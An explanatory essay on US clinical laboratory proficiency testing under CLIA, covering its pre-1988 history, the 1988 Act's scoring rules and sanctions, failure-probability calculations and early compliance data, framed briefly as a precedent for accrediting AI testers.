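# Mandatory proficiency testing and manufacturer certification under CLIA, and what they offer for accrediting AI testers

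## Proficiency testing and laboratory regulation before 1988

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) are the main federal law on medical laboratories in the United States. Their central requirement is proficiency testing (PT), in which an outside body sends the same unknown samples to many laboratories and grades each laboratory's answers against a target. A laboratory that keeps failing can lose the right to test patients' samples. An earlier law, the Clinical Laboratories Improvement Act of 1967, has the same initials but had a far smaller reach. Laboratories were already comparing their answers on shared samples in the 1940s.

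CLIA is also a possible precedent for checking AI testers (the companies, non-profits and government institutes that test frontier AI models), because it requires checks on the organization that performs the test.

### How a laboratory result comes about

When a doctor orders a test, someone draws blood or takes another specimen, and laboratory staff prepare it, analyse it, check the result and send it to the doctor. The substance they measure, such as glucose or cholesterol, is called the analyte. Mistakes can happen at any step, from mislabelling a tube to mistyping a number. Proficiency testing (PT) examines the analysis and typically misses errors made before or after it, according to *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008), a study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

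Most laboratories buy an analyser and a kit from a manufacturer rather than invent their own methods. The kit usually contains reagents, which react with the analyte, and calibrators, which are samples of stated concentration that staff use to set the instrument's scale. If the manufacturer puts the wrong value on a calibrator, every customer's results will have the same error. A PT provider sends out the unknown samples and grades the results. An accreditation organization is a private body that the government approves to inspect laboratories in its place. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is responsible for the government's own part. Within it, the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), since renamed the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, enforces the rules, CDC gives scientific advice, and the Food and Drug Administration approves new diagnostic tests. In 2007,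 Peterson and colleagues listed 15 approved PT programs and six accreditation organizations. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), a professional body, was on both lists.

*Mark Gary Hertzberg, M.D., P.C., v. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2001), a ruling by the HHS Civil Remedies Division on a Michigan laboratory, describes one round of PT, called a PT event. The provider mailed all its subscribers five samples for each analyte at the same time. Each laboratory had to analyse them on its own, as if they came from patients, and report its results. In the third event of 1998, the provider accepted any result from 140 to 233 for the first sample of triglycerides, a blood fat, and from 96 to 160 for the fourth. Both ranges extend about 25 percent either side of their midpoint.

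### Bias, imprecision and the grading of answers

Bias is a constant error in one direction, and imprecision is scatter among repeated measurements. Suppose a blood sample holds exactly 100 milligrams of glucose per decilitre, and two laboratories each measure it five times. Laboratory A gets 111, 112, 112, 113 and 112. Its average is 112, so its bias is +12, and its standard deviation is only 0.7. Laboratory B gets 90, 97, 100, 104 and 109. Its average is 100, so it has no bias, but its standard deviation is 7.2. Averaging repeated tests would make B's results more accurate but wouldn't help A, because A's results would still be about 12 units too high for every patient.

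Real laboratories have both bias and imprecision. In a group of 6,632 laboratories, glucose measurements had a bias of 3.2 percent and an imprecision of 4.1 percent, according to CAP survey figures reproduced in *The Validity of Proficiency Testing* (Lawson, Tholen and colleagues, 1995).

To grade an answer, a PT provider needs a target value, which serves as the right answer, and an acceptance limit, which is the largest distance from the target that still counts as correct. The target can come from a reference method (a slower and more trustworthy procedure), a panel of selected laboratories, or the average of a peer group, meaning the participants who use the same method. Peterson and colleagues say a stable average requires at least about 20 laboratories.

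The choice of target can decide who passes. Suppose the acceptance limit for the glucose sample is 10 percent. Against the reference value of 100, the accepted range is 90 to 110, so B passes on all five readings and A fails on all five. If the provider instead grades A against its peer group, whose members all use the same kit with the same faulty calibrator, the target is the group's average of 112. The accepted range becomes 100.8 to 123.2, and A passes every time. A laboratory in that group that had corrected the fault and reported the true value of 100 would fail.

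The algebra is short. Write one laboratory's answer as

x = T + B + b + e

where T is the true value, B the bias that the whole group shares, b the laboratory's own additional bias and e its random error on the day. In a large group the individual errors roughly cancel, so the peer average is close to T + B. Subtract that from x and what remains is b + e. The shared bias B has dropped out of the grade, and more PT events or tighter limits will not bring it back. Peterson and colleagues warn that this matters most where doctors use a test to follow a patient's response to treatment. Their examples are LDL cholesterol and haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar; for both, several methods in use had a bias against the reference method.

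A commutable sample is a control sample that behaves like a fresh patient sample in every method. Many proficiency testing samples are not commutable, because processing such as freeze-drying changes the material. A method that measures patients' blood correctly may then give a result that is too high or too low for the proficiency testing sample.

Peer groups are useful because they keep a laboratory from failing over a defect in the sample. But if one method's average is 12 units above the rest, a provider cannot tell whether the kit or the sample is wrong. Peterson and colleagues recommended small side studies with fresh frozen samples from a single patient, which would help to distinguish the two causes.

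Regulators can therefore act on either the laboratory or the vendor. A laboratory-level lever acts on the organization that performs the test. PT is the main example, and it is well suited to finding a laboratory like B, with careless technique or a neglected instrument. A vendor-level lever acts on the maker of the measuring tool, and it could remove A's 12 units once, at the factory, for every customer. The market puts some of this pressure on manufacturers without regulation. According to Peterson and colleagues, laboratory managers use PT data to compare methods, and methods with a large relative bias tend to lose customers unless the manufacturer improves them. The federal laboratory statutes of the 1960s relied on the laboratory-level lever.

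### Voluntary surveys, the 1967 Act and Medicare

In 1946, volunteer laboratories in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware ran blood chemistry and haemoglobin tests on 12 samples. Their results differed substantially, and most were unsatisfactory. Peterson and colleagues trace CAP's first voluntary PT program to that survey.

A voluntary program can miss the worst laboratories, because they need not join. Even among those that did join, results were uneven forty years later. In the 1986 CAP data that Lawson and colleagues reproduce, 10.7 percent of subscribers without CAP accreditation returned at least one unacceptable glucose result during the year, against 5.8 percent of those with it. For potassium, the shares were 5.6 and 3.1 percent. Accreditation may not account for the whole difference, since laboratories that volunteer for inspection may have been better to begin with. Lawson and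 colleagues say their studies were not designed to find the cause.

Federal rules arrived in the mid-1960s. The Heritage Foundation's *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs*, which argued for deregulating doctors' laboratories, reports that health officials told a House committee in May 1967 that as many as 25 percent of laboratory tests were wrong. It says that F. William Sunderman, a pathologist and a pioneer of PT, challenged that testimony. The error rate that helped to launch federal regulation was therefore contested from the start.

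Section 5 of the *Partnership for Health Amendments of 1967*, which Congress enacted that December, barred anyone from soliciting or accepting a specimen in interstate commerce unless the laboratory held a federal licence for the procedure. A licence lasted up to three years and cost no more than $125 a year. To get one, a laboratory had to meet standards for quality control, records, equipment and the qualifications of its director and supervisors, and take part in a PT program that the health secretary would set up. The section did not mention a passing score. A wilful violation could bring a year in prison or a $1,000 fine.

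The licensing requirement had wide exemptions. It did not apply to laboratories that never took specimens across a state line, or to doctors and groups of doctors who tested only their own patients. Congress also exempted tests made to decide on an insurance contract, and told the secretary to exempt operations too small to threaten public health. Hospitals and laboratories accredited by CAP or another recognized private body were exempt if the body's standards were at least as strict as the federal ones, so the practice of accepting private inspection in place of government inspection goes back to 1967. PT for the licensed laboratories was running by July 1969, and the National Bureau of Standards later analysed two years of results starting from that month.

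The 1967 Act probably covered less than a tenth of American testing sites. The *National Inventory of Clinical Laboratory Testing Services*, a federal survey of testing in 1996, reports that the Act covered about 13,000 laboratories, mostly hospital and independent ones, and that the 1988 law added about 144,000 sites. That makes the earlier share roughly 8 percent, and Rivers, Dobalian and Germinario also give a figure below 10 percent. Both figures are probably too high. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Quality Assurance and Disciplinary Action for Independent Clinical Laboratories* (1989) counts only 12,000 laboratories under federal regulation of any kind, including Medicare's rules, so the Act's interstate licence alone must have covered fewer.

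Most of the other laboratories were in doctors' offices. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Quality Assurance Physician Office Labs* (1989) surveyed a random sample of 200 physicians' offices and estimated that 98,400 had a laboratory. The sample was small, but earlier guesses had ranged from 20,000 to 200,000. The laboratory industry attributed about a quarter of the country's testing to these offices. Thirty-four states did not regulate office laboratories, five of the other sixteen had not fully implemented their own laws, and nothing restricted the kinds of test a doctor could run.

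Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, supplied the other set of rules. An independent laboratory that wanted Medicare payment had to meet seven conditions, including successful participation in PT for every specialty that had an approved program. Samples usually came once a quarter. If a laboratory failed in three consecutive quarters, or in three out of four, the state agency was supposed to recommend that it lose approval for that specialty. HCFA had to document any mitigating factors before it acted. A laboratory could regain approval by passing PT two quarters in a row, or by passing on-site tests during two state inspections.

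Medicare rarely imposed this penalty. The Inspector General's staff found that it removed 78 of about 4,500 independent laboratories from 1985 to 1987, only 22 of them for PT failures in one or more specialties. The state of enforcement makes it hard to believe that the number was low because nearly all the laboratories were good. No national standard existed for scoring PT, so minimum passing requirements varied from state to state. The same office had reported in 1981 that regulators lacked a single national definition of satisfactory PT performance. PT results also reached state agencies late. Budget cuts had reduced the required inspections to 68 percent of laboratories a year, and HCFA did not inspect weak laboratories more often. Of 37 laboratories that Medicare terminated in 1987, three continued to receive payments without interruption.

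There was also doubt about what the scores measured. Almost 90 percent of the state inspection staff interviewed by the HHS Office of Inspector General believed that laboratories gave PT samples improper special handling, though only 27 states had evidence of it. Peterson and colleagues report that some laboratories analysed the sample several times and reported the average, gave it to their best analyst, or compared answers with another laboratory before sending them in.

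CAP, asked to comment on the Inspector General's draft, advised caution about detailed rules. It agreed that laboratories treated PT samples differently but claimed that this did not turn failing laboratories into passing ones. Arithmetic contradicts that claim for at least one kind of laboratory. If B in the glucose example reports the average of five readings, its scatter falls from about 7 units to about 3, and an imprecise laboratory looks precise. The Joint Commission on the Accreditation of Healthcare Organizations, which accredits hospitals, doubted that rules alone would help and suggested that inspectors watch some laboratories process the samples. Other reviewers wanted providers to vary the identification codes so that two laboratories could not be sure they held the same specimen.

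### The Pap smear reports and the hearings of 1988

The Pap smear, the test that drew public attention, fits this scheme badly. A doctor collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist examines them on a slide under a microscope for signs of cancer. The result is the worker's judgement rather than a number that can be compared with an acceptance limit.

*The Wall Street Journal* covered the subject on its front page on 2 November 1987 and returned to it on 29 December, dates given in *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection* (1989), an article in the medical journal JAMA. According to a summary by the Inspector General's staff, one of the newspaper's articles alleged that Pap tests missed cancer or abnormal cells 20 to 40 percent of the time. An abstract in the archive of IRE, an association of investigative reporters, describes incompetence in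 laboratory "sweatshops" and errors in both cholesterol tests and smears. A television documentary shown in Washington that December reported that untrained staff were reading slides, that some cytotechnologists had to read two to three times the recommended number a day, and that patients had died because of wrong results. Walt Bogdanich won a 1988 Pulitzer Prize for the newspaper's coverage, which The Pulitzer Prizes describes as a "chilling series of reports on faulty testing by American medical laboratories."

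The 20 to 40 percent is a newspaper's figure for the test as a whole, so it may include cancers that no laboratory could have caught because the doctor's sample contained no abnormal cells. The JAMA article held that screening had reduced illness and death from cervical cancer, but urged that the public learn how the system could fail. Still, the differences between laboratories suggest that the laboratories themselves were part of the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *HHS Is Accused of Failing to Act on Lab Test Law* later reported that investigations before the 1988 law had found false negative rates as high as 55 percent at some laboratories.

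Congress held hearings in the spring and summer of 1988 that soon expanded from Pap smears to tests for employee drug use, cholesterol and AIDS antibodies. The worry about AIDS tests was larger than the measured problem. CDC researchers estimated that if all 3.8 million people who married each year took the test, about 1,600 would test positive, and 400 of those results would be false. A quarter of the positive results would therefore be wrong, affecting about one in 9,500 people tested.

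Richard Kusserow, the HHS Inspector General, testified and released his office's draft findings on independent laboratories and doctors' offices. His staff recommended national passing scores for PT, standards for Pap testing, and guidelines to make laboratories treat PT samples like routine work. They also recommended penalties short of expulsion. Almost two-thirds of the state officials they surveyed thought the existing powers were inadequate for some situations, and saw fines as a way to gain leverage. For doctors' offices, the staff proposed regulation based on the complexity of the tests performed, regardless of the laboratory's size.

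CDC had already drafted a uniform PT scheme in December 1987, with a pass mark of 80 percent. CDC stated that the purpose was to find laboratories whose performance threatened public health, not to educate them. CAP's surveys had begun as a way for laboratories to compare themselves with one another, but the same exercise would now decide which laboratories could stay open.

The Reagan administration did not think it needed a new law. It had published a proposed rule on 5 August 1988, and its *Statement of Administration Policy* (1988), issued on 13 September, maintained that HHS could reach the same goals by regulation, though the White House would not object to the bill. The House report on the legislation, which the judge in the Michigan case cited for the law's purpose, focused on the accuracy and reliability of laboratory tests, and so on the health and safety of the people tested. By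 that standard, it made little sense for protection to depend on whether a specimen had crossed a state line. In October Congress passed the *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1988), which require any facility that examines material from the human body for diagnosis, prevention, treatment or the assessment of health to hold a federal certificate.

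## The 1988 Act, its scoring rules and its sanctions

CLIA became law on 31 October 1988. Under the 1967 Act, a laboratory had needed a federal licence only if it handled specimens that crossed state lines. The 1988 Act barred anyone from soliciting or accepting material from the human body for testing unless the laboratory held a federal certificate for that category of test. This requirement covered a doctor who measured glucose for her own patients as well as a commercial laboratory with customers in forty states.

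There are few exceptions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Laboratory Requirements*, which contains the detailed rules under the Act, exempts forensic testing, drug testing by laboratories that another federal agency certifies, and research laboratories that do not report results on individual patients.

### Certificates, waived tests and private inspectors

A certificate lasts up to two years. To get one, a laboratory must give HHS a list of its tests, its methods and the qualifications of its staff. It must also agree to report any change within six months and to admit inspectors, with or without notice. Finally, it must meet federal standards for quality control, records, equipment and personnel, and qualify under a PT program.

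Laboratories pay for the system through fees. Congress told HHS to set certificate fees high enough to cover the general cost of administering the Act, and to charge separately for federal inspections. Budget cuts had reduced Medicare's inspections in the 1980s, and fees made that less likely to happen again.

The Act lets HHS waive simple tests that have an insignificant risk of a wrong result. A test can qualify on any of three grounds: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for home use, its method is so simple and accurate that errors are very unlikely, or performing it badly poses no reasonable risk of harm to the patient. A laboratory that performs only waived tests gets a certificate of waiver for a nominal fee and is exempt from PT, the quality and personnel standards, and routine inspection.

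A laboratory that performs only waived tests has one main remaining duty, which is to follow the manufacturer's instructions. HHS can inspect it after a complaint, when there is reason to suspect a serious risk to health, or at random to check that it performs no other tests. The Code of Federal Regulations lists nine kinds of waived test, including urine dipsticks, urine pregnancy tests and blood glucose readings on meters cleared for home use, and HHS can add others.

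A waived test may be very accurate when people follow the instructions, but exempting waived laboratories from PT removes one of the few ways to find out whether they do. Under the third ground, a test could qualify even if users often got it wrong, as long as the mistakes did no harm.

Every other test is of moderate or high complexity, and PT applies to both. Officials give a test 1, 2 or 3 points on each of seven criteria, such as the knowledge it requires, the stability of its reagents and the judgement needed to interpret the result. A total of 12 or less makes the test moderately complex, and a higher total makes it highly complex. FDA classifies new commercial tests using data the manufacturer submits with its application for approval. A test that nobody has classified counts as highly complex, the category with the strictest rules, until HHS decides otherwise.

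The Act kept the private route to federal approval from 1967. A laboratory can satisfy HHS by showing that an approved accreditation organization has accredited it. The organization must be a nonprofit, its standards must be at least as strict as the federal ones, and it must tell HHS within 30 days when it denies, suspends or withdraws a laboratory's accreditation. HHS must evaluate each organization every year and report the results to Congress. As part of the evaluation, HHS must inspect enough of the organization's laboratories to estimate how well the organization is doing.

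None of these duties falls on the companies that make analysers and test kits. HHS must consider instrument calibration when it writes standards for laboratories, and manufacturers supply data for the complexity score and write the instructions that waived laboratories must follow. But if a manufacturer puts the wrong value on a calibrator and all its customers report glucose 12 units too high, CLIA lets the government act only against the customers. It can order them to retrain their staff, fine them or stop them from testing. To make the manufacturer correct the calibrator, it would need other powers, chiefly those over medical devices.

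### What Congress required of proficiency testing

State agencies had applied different pass marks in the 1980s, and Congress ended that by requiring uniform criteria for each test. The grading system had to show whether a laboratory had performed acceptably in a single quarter and over several consecutive quarters. Proficiency testing had to cover every test for which a laboratory held a certificate, unless HHS decided that a proficiency test for it could not reasonably be developed. Laboratories were to be tested every quarter, but HHS could reduce this to as little as twice a year for a particular test for technical and scientific reasons.

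HHS can approve a PT program that a state or a private nonprofit offers, rather than run one itself, if the provider also gives technical assistance to laboratories trying to qualify. It must check each program every year and withdraw approval from any that no longer meets the standards.

Congress also dealt with the suspicion that laboratories gave PT samples special care. To obtain a certificate, a laboratory must agree to treat PT samples the same way as patients' specimens. As a check, the Act directs HHS to arrange PT on the laboratory's premises, much as the Joint Commission had suggested. The Act says this on-site testing is to assure compliance with "subsection (d)(5)", which does not exist. Congress presumably meant subsection (d)(1)(E), which contains the promise of equal treatment.

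For Pap smears, the Act required HHS to limit how many slides one person may screen in 24 hours, make laboratories record how many slides each person examined and for how long, and specify when slides must be re-examined. PT for Pap smears tests individual workers, under normal working conditions as far as possible. *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires everyone who examines these slides to take and pass a test at least once a year. Laboratories get at least 30 days' notice of announced tests, but tests may also be unannounced.

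Congress was not certain that these requirements would work. The same Act ordered HHS to study whether PT was valid, reliable and accurate, and whether staff qualifications and internal quality control were associated with accurate results. The report was due on 1 May 1990, four months after most of the new standards were supposed to take effect, so PT became a legal requirement before Congress had the evidence it had asked for.

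### The rules of 1992

HHS published its detailed rules on 28 February 1992. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories Performing Tests of Moderate Complexity* sets the start of PT at 1 September 1992 for laboratories already under federal regulation and 1 January 1994 for all others. The Act's own date was 1 January 1990, so doctors' offices and other newly covered sites had four more years.

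The rules also cover fewer tests than the Act seemed to require. PT is compulsory only for analytes on a federal list, known as regulated analytes. According to Olson and Karon (2015), two pathologists on a CAP compliance committee, the list had 83 tests or analytes, and CAP required its own accredited laboratories to take PT for about 300 more. For a test not on the federal list, a laboratory need only verify its accuracy twice a year. One way to do so, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) guide *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral*, is to split a patient's specimen with another laboratory and compare the results.

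Even for a regulated analyte, a laboratory has to take PT only on the instrument or method it mainly uses for patients at the time. A backup analyser may never receive a PT sample. A laboratory with several sites under one certificate rotates PT events among them, so with three sites and three events a year, each site takes the test once a year.

A normal PT event has five samples for each analyte, and there are three events a year. The provider marks each result acceptable or unacceptable, and the laboratory needs 80 percent to pass, so it can miss only one of the five samples. Olson and Karon give the pass mark as 100 percent for blood groups and compatibility tests before a transfusion. In specialties such as chemistry, a laboratory must also score at least 80 percent across all its analytes combined.

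Failing one event is called unsatisfactory performance. Failing two events in a row, or two out of three, is called unsuccessful performance and can lead to sanctions. CAP's system has a further stage, repeat unsuccessful performance, which means becoming unsuccessful again within six events. Six events normally take two years, and the count does not reset each year.

A laboratory can also fail because of administrative mistakes. It scores zero if it returns its results late, and a typing error counts as a wrong answer. It also scores zero if it misses an event, unless it had stopped testing patients at the time, told the provider and the inspectors before the deadline, and taken part in the previous two events. These rules are stricter than a pure test of measurement would be, but typing errors can also reach patients' records.

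The opposite can happen when participants disagree. If the provider finds no consensus on a sample, it does not grade the sample, and CMS warns that the laboratory then receives an artificial score of 100 percent. Laboratories can thus get perfect scores when their poor agreement may be a sign that something is wrong with the test. CMS tells laboratories to check their own accuracy in such cases.

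To ensure equal treatment, the rules require the people who normally do the test to analyse the PT samples along with the day's patient specimens, by the usual method and the usual number of times. Laboratories may not discuss their results with one another before the deadline, even if they belong to the same company. They also may not send a sample elsewhere for analysis. Doing so intentionally originally meant losing the certificate for at least a year, but Congress later softened the penalty. The analyst and the director must sign a statement that they handled the samples routinely, and the laboratory must keep the records for two years. These rules forbid the tricks that inspectors had described in the 1980s, but day-to-day enforcement relies heavily on the honesty of the people being tested.

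The Code of Federal Regulations also defines the target value. For a quantitative test, it can be the average of all participants, after the provider removes results more than three standard deviations from the original average. It can also be a value from a reference method or, if no such method is available, the average of a peer group. The rules permit a true reference value but do not require one. A peer group can have as few as ten participants, half the number Peterson and colleagues thought necessary for a stable average. If individual results have a standard deviation of 3 percent, the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.9 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for twenty.

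Current rules forbid providers from defining a peer group by reagent lot, a practice that would hide a fault in a single lot.

### The chance of failing

The scoring rule can be turned into probabilities. Let p be the chance that a laboratory gives an unacceptable answer on one sample. It passes an event if it misses no samples or exactly one. The chance of missing none is (1 − p)^5, and the chance of missing exactly one is 5p(1 − p)^4, because any of the five could be the one it misses. The chance of failing the event is whatever remains:

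q = 1 − (1 − p)^5 − 5p(1 − p)^4

The laboratory is unsuccessful if it fails exactly two of three events or all three. The chance of that, u, is

u = 3q²(1 − q) + q³

Two failures in a row don't need a separate term, because they always fall within some run of three events.

A laboratory's haemoglobin A1c results might average 4 percent too high, with a standard deviation of 3 percent. Federal rules now accept results within 8 percent of the target, so the upper limit would be 4 percentage points, or 1.33 standard deviations, above the laboratory's average. If its errors follow a normal distribution, about 9.1 percent of its results would exceed that limit. The lower limit is four standard deviations below the average, so almost no results would fall below it. With p at 9.1 percent, q is 6.9 percent and u is 1.4 percent.

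The table gives the same calculation for five laboratories, all with a limit of 8 percent.

| Bias | Imprecision (standard deviation) | Misses one sample | Fails an event | Fails at least two of three events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 0.8% | 0.06% | about one in a million |
| 4% | 3% | 9.1% | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| 6% | 3% | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| 8% | 3% | 50% | 81% | 91% |
| 0% | 6% | 18% | 23% | 13% |

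A good laboratory is very unlikely to fail by chance, which matters because failure can stop it from testing. But the rule is slow to catch mediocre laboratories. If 8 percent is the largest error a doctor can tolerate, the laboratory with a 4 percent bias gives an intolerable result to about one patient in eleven. Yet over two years, or six events, its chance of being unsuccessful at any point is only about 3.8 percent. Repeat failure requires at least three failed events out of six, which has a chance below 0.6 percent.

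Those figures are for a single analyte. A laboratory that performed equally poorly on twenty analytes, with independent errors, would have about a 24 percent chance of being unsuccessful on at least one of them in any three events. PT is therefore better at detecting that a generally weak laboratory has a problem than at finding all of its problems.

The pass mark also greatly affects how often a laboratory fails. A laboratory that misses 1 percent of samples will fail about one event in a thousand if the pass mark is 80 percent, and about one in twenty if it is 100 percent, as it is for blood groups. The stricter mark makes sense for blood groups, where one wrong answer can kill a patient, but applying it to every analyte would put many competent laboratories under investigation.

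Grading by peer group weakens the rule further, because it hides any bias the whole group shares. If the 4 percent bias is shared, the chance of failing two events in three drops from 1.4 percent to about one in a million.

Averaging repeat measurements can have a similar effect. The rules forbid it unless the laboratory does the same with patient samples. If the last laboratory in the table reported the average of five readings, its standard deviation would fall from 6 to 2.7 percent, and its chance of being unsuccessful would fall from 13 percent to below one in ten million.

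All these figures assume a constant bias and normally distributed errors that are independent from sample to sample. In practice, staff usually analyse the five samples together, so a fault that day can spoil several of them. In the extreme case where all five pass or fail together, the 4 percent laboratory would fail 9.1 percent of events instead of 6.9, and its chance of being unsuccessful would rise from 1.4 to 2.3 percent. Bias can also change when a laboratory opens a new batch of calibrator or repairs an instrument. A normal distribution also does not account for late forms, typing errors or swapped tubes, which can cause a laboratory with an excellent instrument to fail.

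### From a failed event to reinstatement

Olson and Karon give an example of a laboratory that scores 20, 60, 100 and 20 percent in four consecutive events. Suppose these are a CAP-accredited hospital laboratory's potassium scores.

After a first unsatisfactory score, the laboratory must find out what went wrong, train its staff, get any technical help it needs and keep a record of the remedy for two years. It must also consider whether patients received wrong results during the same period. CAP does not require a formal reply at this stage, although its inspectors may later ask for the record. CMS recommends an investigation even after a score of 80 percent, because the cause of one missed sample may lead to worse failures later.

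The second score makes the laboratory's performance unsuccessful. CAP now requires the laboratory to return a form describing what it has done. For a first unsuccessful performance, the government may order training or technical assistance instead of a sanction. It cannot do this if patients are in immediate danger, if the laboratory cannot show that it has taken steps to correct the problem, or if the laboratory has a poor record. Before 1988, Medicare mainly responded to failure by removing a laboratory's approval. Officials were reluctant to do that, so Congress gave them a milder first option.

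The laboratory could also stop testing potassium voluntarily. Under the CMS guide, which applies to laboratories the government inspects itself, the laboratory would have to tell its state agency before receiving a letter ordering it to stop. If it then passed two events in a row, it might avoid losing Medicare and Medicaid payments.

In the example, the laboratory continues testing and scores 100 percent in the third event. A year after the first failure, it scores 20 percent again. Because it has now failed three of four events, CAP orders it to stop testing patients for potassium, and the director must sign an affidavit confirming that it has stopped. The laboratory can continue its other tests. The hospital could legally report potassium results to doctors throughout the year between the first failure and this order.

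To resume testing, the laboratory must identify the root cause, correct it, analyse the effect on patients and document any retraining. It must also pass two consecutive PT events, one of which may take place on site. It can buy samples for these events as soon as it believes it has fixed the fault, without waiting for the regular schedule. The suspension lasts at least six months, even if the laboratory passes both events sooner.

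Passing two events in a row is only modest evidence that a laboratory has recovered. The laboratory in the table with a 6 percent bias would have about a 39 percent chance of doing so even if it changed nothing. Inspectors therefore have to rely heavily on the explanation of the cause and need to judge whether it is convincing.

The six-month minimum has been in the federal rules since the 1990s, but CAP did not always enforce it. Olson and Karon report that CAP used to decide whether a laboratory could resume testing once it had submitted acceptable documents. CAP began to insist on the full six months after CMS clarified the requirement, shortly before their article. They worried about the effect on patients, because a hospital cannot easily send out tests such as blood gases, potassium or compatibility checks when doctors need the results quickly.

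Few CAP laboratories reach that point. In 2014, CAP accredited more than 7,000 laboratories and sent 23 orders to cease testing, or about one for every 300 laboratories. Sixteen of the orders concerned chemistry. Seven of the 23 were for tests of oxygen pressure in blood. Olson and Karon think these seven likely reflect the difficulty of handling the PT specimens.

Olson and Karon call the laboratories' performance "truly outstanding." The low number is consistent with that, but a lenient rule would also produce it. Under the assumptions above, a laboratory with a constant 4 percent bias would hardly ever receive an order. The number also excludes every laboratory that CAP does not accredit.

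### Fines, closure and appeals

PT failure is one of several violations that can bring sanctions. Others include unqualified staff, missing quality control and refusing entry to inspectors. Congress gave HHS three intermediate sanctions so that the department would not have to choose between warning a laboratory and closing it. HHS can impose a plan of correction with deadlines, a fine, or visits by a state monitor at the laboratory's expense. The monitor checks that the laboratory makes the corrections but cannot hire or dismiss staff or run the laboratory. If the laboratory takes part in Medicare, the government can also suspend Medicare payments for some or all of its tests.

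The heavier sanctions apply to the laboratory's certificate, which HHS can limit to certain kinds of test, suspend or revoke. If a violation is serious enough, HHS can do this without trying the intermediate sanctions first. Officials consider how dangerous the problem is, how long it has lasted, whether it has happened before, and whether the laboratory has made progress in fixing it. A laboratory with a certificate of waiver cannot receive the intermediate sanctions, so officials can use only the heavier ones if it breaks the rules.

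The Act capped fines at $10,000 for each violation or each day of substantial noncompliance. Subpart R of the current *Laboratory Requirements* sets two basic ranges, which HHS adjusts for inflation. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026), which took effect on 28 January 2026, sets the following amounts.

| Seriousness | Basic range, per day or violation | Current range, per day or violation |
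|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger to patients or the public | $3,050–$10,000 | $8,010–$26,262 |
| No immediate danger | $50–$3,000 | $132–$7,877 |

Officials have a lot of discretion within these ranges. A laboratory that is out of compliance for sixty days, but poses no immediate danger, could be fined anywhere from $7,920 to $472,620. Officials consider the severity of the violation, the laboratory's history, its intentions and the quality of its records. They may reduce the proposed fine by 35 percent if the laboratory does not ask for a hearing.

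Before imposing an intermediate sanction, the government must explain it in writing and allow at least ten days for a reply. The sanction can take effect 15 days after notice, or five days if there is immediate danger. If a laboratory has not corrected a serious deficiency within 12 months of the inspection, the government cancels its approval for Medicare payment and proposes to limit, suspend or revoke its certificate.

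The laboratory has 60 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge. It can then appeal to the HHS appeals board and, for fines and certificate sanctions, to a federal court of appeals. It can contest the decision to impose an intermediate sanction, but not the choice of sanction or the daily amount of the fine.

If a laboratory appeals, its certificate cannot be revoked until a judge upholds the revocation. An appeal also delays suspension or limitation of the certificate, unless patients are in immediate danger or the laboratory has refused inspection or a reasonable request for information. It does not delay the loss of Medicare approval, so a laboratory that depends on older patients may lose much of its income months before a judge decides whether it can keep its certificate.

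Under the 1988 Act, revoking a laboratory's certificate also bars anyone who owned or operated it at the time from owning or operating another certified laboratory for two years. The rules define an owner as a person with any interest in the laboratory, apart from publicly traded shares, and an operator can include the laboratory's director. The ban prevents someone from closing a bad laboratory and opening another under a new name. But it can also affect well-run laboratories, since a person who owns five and loses the certificate of one cannot keep the other four.

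The government can ask a federal court to stop any activity that is a significant hazard to public health. An intentional violation of the Act is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison for a first conviction and up to three years for a later one.

### Public lists and test scores

To inform doctors and patients about these sanctions, Congress told HHS to publish a list every year from 1 April 1990, covering the previous calendar year. The list names laboratories whose certificates have been revoked, suspended or limited, those under intermediate sanctions, and those whose accreditation has been withdrawn, with the reasons. It also includes convictions for fraud and exclusions from Medicare. The Code of Federal Regulations adds appeal decisions and the dates on which officials verified that laboratories had corrected their problems.

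A sanction imposed in January may not appear in the annual list until the following year, so the government has to notify the public each time it suspends, limits or revokes a certificate, or cancels Medicare approval. It can also demand the names of a sanctioned laboratory's clients and write to them directly.

Ordinary PT scores get less publicity. The Act requires HHS to make them available on a reasonable basis to anyone who asks, with an explanation of how to interpret them, and each laboratory must authorize its PT provider to release the data for that purpose. A doctor choosing between two laboratories that have never been sanctioned would find neither on the annual list. The doctor would have to request their scores to learn that one had failed a third of its testing events while the other had passed them all.

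## Laboratory performance after testing became compulsory, 1994 to 2007

Doctors' offices and other newly covered laboratories had to begin PT by 1 January 1994. Their failure rates fell substantially over the next ten years. It is much harder to establish whether patients' results also improved, because most of these laboratories had no PT scores from before the requirement began.

### The first compulsory year

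The fullest figures for 1994 come from CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Performance on Proficiency Testing Samples* (1996). CDC collected about 1.2 million scores from 17,058 laboratories in the seven largest PT programs. It compared hospital and independent laboratories, which had been under federal rules before 1988, with doctors' offices and with a mixed group that included clinics, dialysis centres and health fairs.

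| Laboratories | Share of the sample | Satisfactory PT events | Failure rates on ten common tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and independent | 43% | 97% | 1.2–5.3% |
| Doctors' offices | 36% | 89% | 4.1–15.9% |
| Other sites | 21% | 94% | 2.1–11.6% |

CDC also calculated that the odds of failure for haemoglobin were 6.0 times as high in doctors' offices as in hospital and independent laboratories. The odds ratio was 4.9 for cholesterol, 3.8 for glucose and 2.4 for HDL cholesterol. On each of the twenty tests that offices performed most often, hospital and independent laboratories did best and offices did worst.

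Peterson and colleagues also cite a 1998 JAMA article by Stull and others, which gives a satisfactory rate of 97 percent for hospital and independent laboratories and 91 percent for all other laboratories. Combining CDC's two newly covered groups also gives about 91 percent, so the article seems to describe the same scores and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

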